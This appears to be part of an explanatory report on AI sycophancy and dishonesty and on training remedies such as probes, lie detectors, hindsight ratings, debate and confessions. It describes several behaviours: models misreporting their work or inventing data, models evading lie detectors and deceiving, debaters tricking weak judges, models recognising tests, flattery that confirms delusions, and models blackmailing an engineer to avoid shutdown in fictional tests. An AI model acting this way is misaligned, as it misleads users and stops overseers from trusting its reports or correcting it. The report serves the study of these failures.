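OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the scorer detects crude praise but misses selective framing, training on its scores will remove the praise and may leave or even encourage the selective framing. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the system card, makes this objection, arguing that targeting the visible behaviour could teach a model flattery that people don't notice. It still considers the reduction in sycophancy a large improvement in the short term.

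Tests by outsiders help here because OpenAI didn't train on their scores. In the ELEPHANT results described earlier, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on quarrels and clear guidance, but worse on doubtful assumptions. So the improvement also appears outside OpenAI's own measure, but not in everything that matters to the baker.

Developers have also tested one another's models. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a joint exercise that used simulated conversations. Anthropic had a Claude-based agent conduct thousands of them, and found that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model often did as well as or better than its own best public models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that the Claude models also regularly showed sycophancy, sometimes confirming a user's delusions. A company has less reason to be lenient with a competitor's models, but both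 companies acknowledged that the tests were artificial.

Later published results cover different behaviours. The Claude Sonnet 5 card of June 2026 reported less sycophancy but slightly more undue discouragement. Google announced in November 2025 that Gemini 3 showed reduced sycophancy, but gave no figure. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec, the company's published rules for their behaviour. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

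Honesty was one of the areas that improved, but the overall figure also covers much else, such as whether a chatbot follows an instruction to reply only in haiku. The test covers the whole document with 596 prompts, most of them simple, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the responses. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

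These results can't be joined into a single trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that scores in different cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. A reader can compare a new model with its predecessor on the same test, and most such comparisons favour the new model. But multiplying these improvements together wouldn't show how much less a 2026 model flatters people than GPT-4o did.

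### Honesty about the model's own work

An assistant can also mislead people about what it has done. If the baker asks for a comparison with rival bakeries and the assistant's web search fails, an honest response would mention the failure. OpenAI tested this kind of honesty in GPT-5 by giving models tasks they couldn't complete as asked. The table shows how often their responses were deceptive.

| Obstacle | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
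|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an impediment the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing tools that don't work | 61% | 11% |
| Question about an image that isn't there | 87% | 9% |

Later models have not improved steadily. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 gave more overconfident answers than its predecessor but presented partial answers as complete less often. OpenAI suspected that grader errors might explain some of the apparent worsening.

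During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the summaries the model wrote to continue its work sometimes included instructions to conceal mistakes. In one example, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that such instructions appeared in 2.15% of the monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

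GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests designed to provoke misreporting. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. These ratios compare two models in difficult cases, so they don't show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

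The next release partly reversed the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models don't reliably mention such obstacles without being told to.

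Approval may contribute to this fault, because a report that looks complete can please a rater who can't see what is missing. Lang and colleagues call this kind of concealment deceptive inflation. But an automated grader can make the same mistake. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI attributes some deception to models learning to trick "fallible graders", which could be people or programs. The published rates don't show how much either kind of grader contributed.

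Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes these measurements harder to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

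Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so awareness of testing may distort the measured rates more than it distorts the ranking of models. However, the study covered obedience to warnings, not flattery.

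### Requests for personal guidance

Real conversations avoid some of these problems because the people in them want advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. An automated classifier identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

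A second classifier classified Claude's behaviour as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, hold a position when challenged, praise in proportion to merit, and speak frankly. By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, the two topics that Anthropic singled out as exceptions. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% ÷ 9%).

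In the relationship conversations, Claude repeatedly agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also repeatedly helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. The first pattern resembles the ELEPHANT result, in which models often said that whichever party told the story was not at fault.

Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations partly because users disagree with it more often. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if those two rates applied to every topic, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point. Pushback would need a much larger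 effect in relationship conversations to explain most of the gap, so users' one-sided accounts probably matter more.

The comparison also isn't controlled. People may push back more often when the right answer is less clear, and pushback gives Claude another way to fail, because one of the classifier's criteria is holding a position when challenged.

Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that reproduced these difficulties. Researchers tested the models by having them continue, from partway through, real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. In one conversation,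 a user wanted praise for some writing and then an estimate of their intelligence based on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Claude Mythos Preview replied that it didn't have enough information to judge.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since much else changed between the models. Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, and the researchers checked only a small subset by hand. Dubois and colleagues found that two AI graders could give very different sycophancy scores to the same responses, so another company's classifier might have produced a figure other than 9%.

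The transcripts also don't show whether Claude is right, for example when it agrees with a user that a partner is manipulative. The classifier can detect a verdict that goes beyond the evidence but not a cautious verdict that is wrong, so a low rate of sycophancy doesn't mean the advice was good.

### Advice with consequences

Many people who ask for guidance have a lot at stake. Anthropic found questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. An assistant could harm these people by flattering them, but also in other ways.

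Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, tested whether models would write medical information that they had the knowledge to recognise as false. They gave five models requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. One request claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, which is Tylenol's active ingredient. The GPT models complied every time. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts first, they refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

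The models had learned the facts, so ordinary ignorance doesn't explain the result. Approval-seeking isn't clearly the cause either, because the user gave an instruction rather than asking for an opinion, and a model could learn to obey such instructions from written examples alone. The remedy suggests that the models prioritized the task over checking its premise. The experiment measured what the models wrote but not whether it harmed patients, and the models are now old.

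Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full descriptions, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual sources. People using the models often left out important details, and they didn't always pick out the correct suggestion from the response. Flattery doesn't explain this result, and an honest model can still fail if it doesn't ask for the facts it needs.

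In law, agreement with the user is one source of error among several. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that specialised research tools from two leading legal publishers gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Some errors came from retrieving the wrong documents or misreading the right ones, and others from accepting a false premise in the question. When the researchers asked one tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the case that established same-sex marriage across the United States, its answer didn't mention that she had joined the majority. A lawyer would need to check the citation whatever the cause of the error, but asking a neutral question makes only the false-premise errors less likely.

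In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on financial decisions, however, an ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors even though it was somewhat sycophantic.

The study closest to the baker's situation is a field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis and colleagues gave a random group a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. The mentor had no effect on average performance. Compared with similar owners without the mentor, those whose businesses were doing well at the start did about 15% better, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse.

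Sycophancy could produce this pattern. If struggling owners propose weaker plans, a mentor that encourages everyone will do them more harm. But Otis and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the messages suggested another explanation, that these owners asked for help with harder problems. Generic advice that a healthy business can afford to follow might also ruin a fragile one. The experiment didn't vary how candid the mentor was, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that advice can leave some people worse off in a market, where the outcome is money rather than a rating.

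### What developers gain from pleasing users

Developers have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people were more willing to return to an adviser that had affirmed them, and OpenAI's pre-release A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. User approval can also influence which model a person gets. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it used a router to choose which version would answer each request, and it trained that router on signals that included users' preferences and measured correctness.

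Users sometimes push directly for the more agreeable model. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people asked for the older model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within about a week. These users may have missed its warmth or familiarity more than its flattery. Either way, a company that makes its assistant more candid risks annoying some of its most devoted customers.

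After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is still a form of approval, but it can reflect what users have learned since they first read a response. The baker might rate an encouraging review highly on the day it arrives, but much lower after a year of losing £28 on each new subscriber. Later feedback may not catch every error, since someone who was wrongly told that a quarrel was all their sister's fault may never find out.

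Flattery can also harm the developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had affirmed his suicidal thoughts. That October, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies a reason to prevent the most dangerous kinds of agreement, but much less reason to prevent an assistant from being too kind about a business plan.

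OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update after four days, and in September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes carried on with work without asking permission, and it was more likely to misreport what it had or hadn't done. The cancellation set OpenAI back against Anthropic, which launched a competing model the day the news broke.

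The second case shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a capable model partly because it is dishonest about its work. It is weaker evidence about flattery, because businesses that pay for an agent want accurate reports from it, so honesty and commercial interest largely coincide. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, from Asianet Newsable, reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, and that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A harder test of the commercial incentive would be a model that users rate highly and keep using, but that praises too many bad plans. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which was close to such a model.

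## Trials of other training signals

The least drastic remedy for a biased reward is to keep raters' approval as the training signal and subtract the part of the reward that comes from agreement. Other remedies give raters more information, or replace their opinions with a check, a written principle or a debate between models.

### Subtracting the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems describe how training amplifies a reward gap, also work out how much reward to subtract for agreement. They require only that the trained model agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Among the models that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced, so that the correction changes as little else as possible. They prove that the way to get this model is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward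 of every agreeing response.

Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the average among its corrections. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty divides the weight of every agreeing response by e^(βλ), so training now multiplies the odds by (m₁/m₀) × e^(−βλ). The odds stay where they began when this factor equals 1, which gives

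λ* = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)},

where log is the natural logarithm. On some prompts corrections already earn more than agreement. The logarithm is then negative, the penalty is zero, and training continues to reduce agreement.

In the baker's case, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 2, the ratio m₁/m₀ is e², so λ* = 1. This penalty cancels the reward gap, so the model agrees 20% of the time, the same as before training, rather than 65%. Agreement doesn't fall further because the condition requires only that training not increase it. A developer could reduce agreement to about 3% by doubling the penalty, but this would move the model further from what raters preferred.

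The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer trains the model. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the flattering responses were so effusive that raters rejected them, the formula gives a penalty of zero at β = 0.1, 0.63 at β = 1 and 0.74 at β = 2. A developer who tuned the penalty in a short trial run would set it too low for the full run.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement unchanged. Suppose two prompts are equally common and both start at 20% agreement, but one has a reward gap of 1 and the other has none. At β = 2, a single penalty of about 0.65 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 34% on the first prompt and falls to 6% on the second.

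The formula applies only where the user's belief is false, so someone must know which beliefs are false. That is easy with trivia, but with the baker's plan it requires knowing how long subscribers will stay, which is what the assessment is supposed to estimate. A developer could apply the penalty to every prompt, but that would also discourage agreement with bakers who are right. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when they adjusted reward models.

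### Detectors and their blind spots

The penalty also needs a way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues don't test one, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar correction in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from a reward model's internal activity. Then they scaled the probe's score to vary about three quarters as much as the reward and subtracted it from the reward.

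One test of the corrected reward used feedback on 300 poems, which the user claimed to like or dislike. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. With the original reward, the chosen comments favoured the liked poems more strongly as the number of candidates grew. With the corrected reward, this difference shrank.

Poems have no answer key, so the penalty was in fact tested on a question of merit. But the test measured only whether the user's feelings influenced the comments, so a reviewer who gave every poem the same mild praise would have passed. Choosing the best of 32 responses also puts much less pressure on a detector than a full training run does, and Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle.

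Strong pressure increases the kinds of agreement that the detector misses. Suppose the baker's model agrees in 20% of its responses, and the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, perhaps because it agrees through selective framing. With a penalty of 1 and β = 2, agreement rises to 29%, nearly half of it undetected. At β = 4, agreement reaches 61%, about six sevenths of it undetected. The detector would then flag only about 9% of all responses, down from 18% at the start, even though agreement had tripled.

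Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a true response and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's log records that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, using true labels for 5% of the examples. Simulated raters then labelled the rest, assigning a reward of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a true response and −1 to a detected lie.

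If the detector caught a random share t of lies, the average reward for a lie would be 2 − 3t, which is less than the reward for honesty once t exceeds one third. But a model can learn which lies the detector misses, and those still get twice the reward for honesty. When Cundy and Gleave used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses of its own, some of the models evaded the detector and deceived users more than 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was strong enough. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of responses and so explores less, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

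These were blunt lies about facts in the prompt, and the model had learned to be fairly honest before the experiment. A review that mentions the baker's fatal problem in its last sentence would probably be harder for a detector to recognise.

A developer can penalise a model for basing its preferences on sycophancy, instead of looking for sycophancy in the response. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compare this to screening résumés, where a system may recognise an applicant's gender but its score shouldn't change when the gender does. During direct preference optimisation, they measured how much the model's preference for one response over another depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy, and penalised the square of that amount.

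They tried this on the problem that Blank and colleagues had identified, in which a model becomes sycophantic from preference data that contains almost no visibly sycophantic examples. Methods that changed only the data or only the training objective failed. The new penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data or harming the models' general abilities. A newly fitted probe could still detect the concept inside the models after training, so training hadn't hidden it from monitoring. In separate experiments on models that cheat at tasks, the original probe became much less reliable when training could alter the activity it measured. A developer who trains against a probe should therefore refit it before relying on it again.

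A model can also hold its position too firmly and ignore new evidence, such as a year of the baker's sales records. Mohsin (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, argues that a single reward score does not distinguish giving in to pressure from ignoring evidence, and splits the reward into five terms: resisting pressure, keeping to the information supplied, holding a consistent position, not agreeing for its own sake, and being factually correct. Training with this reward reduced sycophancy in five base models. It also reduced the influence of a user's suggested answer by up to 17 percentage points, although the training had not included that form of pressure. The term for factual correctness still needs questions with known answers.

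### Better-informed raters

Better-informed raters would change the comparisons themselves, whereas penalties leave raters' mistakes in the data. Suppose ordinary raters prefer a response agreeing with the baker over a correction 60% of the time, and retail accountants prefer it only 10% of the time. If accountants supply a share q of the comparisons, the response agreeing with the baker wins 0.6 − 0.5q of them. Once q exceeds 20%, that response loses more often than it wins, and the reward gap turns negative. A minority of expert comparisons could therefore reverse the effect of training on such a prompt.

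Experts are expensive, so a developer has to know which prompts to send them. Cundy and Gleave designed their lie detector to flag the responses that a careful rater should review. Some questions, such as who was to blame for a family quarrel, have no obvious experts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having strangers rate responses, instead of the users who wrote the prompts, might remove some bias. But strangers also lack facts needed to judge some responses, such as how long customers keep a bread subscription.

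Another way to inform raters is to show them the consequences of a conversation before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), who also wrote *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a training method in *RLHS*. Waiting for real consequences would take too long and could hurt people, so a language model simulates them. In a simulated shop, a customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, then learns whether the product has the feature the chatbot promised, and only then rates the conversation.

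The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can raise its immediate rating by making a customer too optimistic about a television, but its description doesn't change how sharp the screen is. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even when the simulator is the model's own imperfect picture of the world.

They then had 200 people shop with help from a small model, Llama-3-8b. One version had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. The customer's true utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

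| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1–5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1–5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions before they saw the outcome, so a developer could not have told from ratings collected then which version was misleading customers. The average customer who used the version trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing.

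A larger language model playing the customer supplied all the ratings used in training, and the human participants tested only the finished models. The benefits also carried over only partly to other tasks. On a general test of trustworthiness, the version trained on hindsight made things up less often than the starting model, but its sycophancy score improved only from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

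In the shop, the simulator could look up the outcome in a table of product features. No such table exists for the bakery, so the simulator would have to forecast how long subscribers stay. If it forecasts ten months, the rater will see a small profit and reward the review that predicted it. Hindsight simulation could therefore make a model more honest without making its judgement more accurate.

People who judge advice in hindsight also tend to miss when it was too discouraging. Customers in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products. Similarly, a baker who abandons a good plan after a harsh review will never learn that it would have been profitable.

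### Checks on the result

A verifiable reward uses a check instead of raters. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people less. But a check tests only for what someone has written into it. As Fel and colleagues point out, a model that solves a programming task and a model that passes by reading the tests can earn the same reward. OLMo 3's results after its final training stage suggest that such rewards also don't guarantee independence on questions of opinion.

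A check's scoring rule can also discourage honesty about uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. A developer can avoid this by asking the model for a probability and deducting from its score the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

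Each subscriber to the baker's scheme costs £60 and brings in £8 a month, so the scheme breaks even if subscribers stay for seven and a half months. If a model believes there is a 70% chance of this and states 70%, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it states 90% to please the baker, its expected loss rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. The model minimises its expected loss by stating what it believes, regardless of what the baker hopes to hear.

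Part of a plan's merit can therefore be checked as a forecast, and a developer could train a model on old plans whose results are known. The collection would need to include failed businesses, which leave fewer records, and exclude any whose outcome appeared in the model's earlier training data. The forecast would still leave out whether a thin profit is worth a year of early mornings, which depends on what the baker wants. It is hard to name any later event that would settle how good the writing in a draft chapter is.

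Some researchers have tried to get a training signal from the model's own answers, without an answer key. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. The paper applies this method to groups of responses from a model and proves that, in very large groups, sycophantic answers score lower on average than honest ones.

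The paper's experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that sycophancy fell because the reward rises as an answer becomes rarer. Such a reward favours corrections if 12 of a model's 16 responses agree with the baker and 4 correct him, but it also favours a single eccentric objection if the other 15 responses give a sound assessment. This could help a model that agrees too much, but rarity is a poor general guide to the truth.

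### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that judges responses by written principles, an approach Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI. A model criticises and revises responses according to the principles, and its comparisons between responses train the reward model. A principle such as "praise work in proportion to its merit" can apply to poems and business plans as easily as to arithmetic, and an AI judge is not rating feedback on its own work. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to human preferences rather than to a flaw in how reward models learn, and they regard this finding as support for such methods.

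But human preferences can re-enter training through the principles, as in the rubric for social harmony that Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtained. They can also re-enter through the AI judge, which has usually been preference-trained itself. The AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did.

*RLHS* provides further evidence of this problem. Its chatbot learned to mislead customers through training on immediate ratings from a language model, so replacing people with an AI judge did not prevent the harm. But Liang and colleagues had told the judge to act as a customer, and a judge told to value honesty might have rated the conversations differently.

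Even an unbiased judge with a good principle has to be able to tell good work from bad. A judge that accepts two years as a plausible subscription length will rate praise for the baker's plan as proportionate, and so will reward a bad review despite applying the principle faithfully.

### Debate between models

Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't spot an answer's flaws alone. Two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only needs to follow the argument, which may be easier than finding the answer. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

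*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy with people judging claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Debate also led fewer people to abandon correct beliefs, though its effects varied with what they had believed beforehand and how strongly. Because the judges had opinions of their own, this is encouraging evidence for using debate on contested questions. After a debate, language models playing people with particular beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

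Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so the judge will usually be a model, often one weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate, consultancy and judging the answer alone as ways for a weaker model to label a stronger model's answers for training, and reports a benefit from debate. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that weaker models, unlike people, failed to correct their judgements. The results may be compatible, because scoring an answer after hearing a critic is a different task from revising an existing opinion.

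A debater that trains against a judge can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a trial in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to trick the judge. In another trial, debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate held up best, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

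In a debate about the bakery, the opposing model would have a strong incentive to attack the two-year assumption, so the fatal objection would be hard to hide. The judge would still have to decide whether it was fatal, and a skilful critic can make a sound plan look reckless. The trials can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions with known answers, so they can't show how often debate leads a judge to the right verdict on a plan.

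### A separate reward for admitting faults

Another approach keeps the main reward unchanged and separately rewards the model for reporting what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" after each answer. The confession listed the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any points of uncertainty. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that had cheated lost no reward by admitting it.

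In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, in which case the model failed to confess a higher share of its misconduct. For example, if it had misbehaved in 30% of responses, it would have failed to confess in about 15% of those.

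OpenAI also trained models using a weak judge, which the models could fool, to score both their answers and their confessions. The models learned to exploit the judge in their answers, and the true accuracy of those answers fell, but their confessions became more accurate. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth about a response, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account of it. If so, confession training might work where nobody has the right answers.

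For that reason, confessions could help with assessments. A confession only has to report honestly whether the review left out an objection that the model had identified as serious. It does not have to establish whether the bakery plan is good. But OpenAI tested the method on cheating, invented facts and broken instructions, and did not report a test on softened feedback. When confessions failed, the model had usually not detected that it had done anything wrong, and a model that habitually overpraises may not detect that either. The experiment was also small, and a confession reveals a bad answer without preventing it. The baker would benefit only if the developer showed the confession to users or used it to correct the review.

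Training a model to confess could also change its ordinary answers, because the same network writes both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the persona therefore can't improve or harm that answer. The paper also cites encouraging evidence from a related method, in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions went on to admit hidden objectives in quite different tests.

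### Teaching reasons, and how far the lesson carries

All of these remedies need training in some situations to change behaviour in others, because no developer can collect examples of every situation. Early attempts to reduce sycophancy had trouble achieving this. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues trained four models on examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on the kind of survey question used in training, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about philosophy and politics.

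In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the same difficulty with tests that put Anthropic's Claude models in charge of tasks in fictional companies and gave them a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

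Training on examples less like the test worked even better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. A model drafted each response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution. Training on these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, using less than a twentieth of the text that examples resembling the test required for the same result. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%, so the conversations did little good unless the responses closely followed the written principles.

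The approval score used in Anthropic's preference training did not help select good examples. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered the training conversations with it, the results were worse than when they used a model that simply checked whether the assistant had declined the temptation. They suspect the score was a poor guide to proper conduct in such unusual situations.

Training directly on cases like the test also made the test less useful as a warning, because it improved the score without reducing misconduct in separate audits. The same could happen if a developer trained a model on thousands of overpraised poems and then measured its honesty with more poems.

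*Teaching Claude Why* provides the best of this evidence that what a model learns in one kind of situation can carry over to a very different one, and its method doesn't require known correct answers. But it measured blackmail and sabotage, and resisting those is different from telling an anxious baker that a plan loses money. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods do not replace good rewards in later training.

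Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that the most obvious training carried over badly, but it suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* are not yet typical, even at Anthropic.

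Lindsey adds that failures may become harder to notice because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Developers who read a model's reasoning to check whether it noticed a flaw in a plan will have less to read.

### How the remedies compare

The remedies correct different faults, so a developer could combine several of them. A debate might expose the baker's two-year assumption, scoring forecasts could encourage a realistic estimate of how long subscribers will stay, and a confession could reveal whether the final review included the bad news. The table compares what each remedy requires and the extent of the evidence for it.

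| Training signal | What it requires | Best evidence | Reach beyond checkable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval minus a penalty for agreement** | A reliable detector and, in the exact version, knowledge of which beliefs are false | Feedback on 300 poems depended less on the user's feelings | Can make verdicts more independent, but not better informed |
| **Expert or independent raters** | People who know the subject and have no stake in the verdict | Mostly theory, plus the reform of pollution audits in Gujarat | As far as the experts' own judgement |
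| **Ratings given in hindsight** | Real outcomes or a good simulator | Shoppers' regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% | Plans with foreseeable results; weak on good plans that users abandon |
| **Verifiable rewards** | A check that the model can't cheat | Models trained on true correctness became more accurate and less misleading | Forecasts within a plan, but not whether the plan is worthwhile |
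| **AI feedback under written principles** | Sound principles and a judge that can apply them | Rewriting advice to fit a constitution greatly reduced misconduct | Applies to any question, but inherits the judge's tastes and gaps |
| **Debate** | A judge who can follow the argument and resist tricks | People judged COVID-19 claims more accurately | Can expose hidden flaws; untested on the merit of plans |
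| **Separate reward for confession** | A model that knows what it did wrong | Unconfessed misconduct in 4.4% of cases | Can report withheld criticism, but not criticism the model never thought of |
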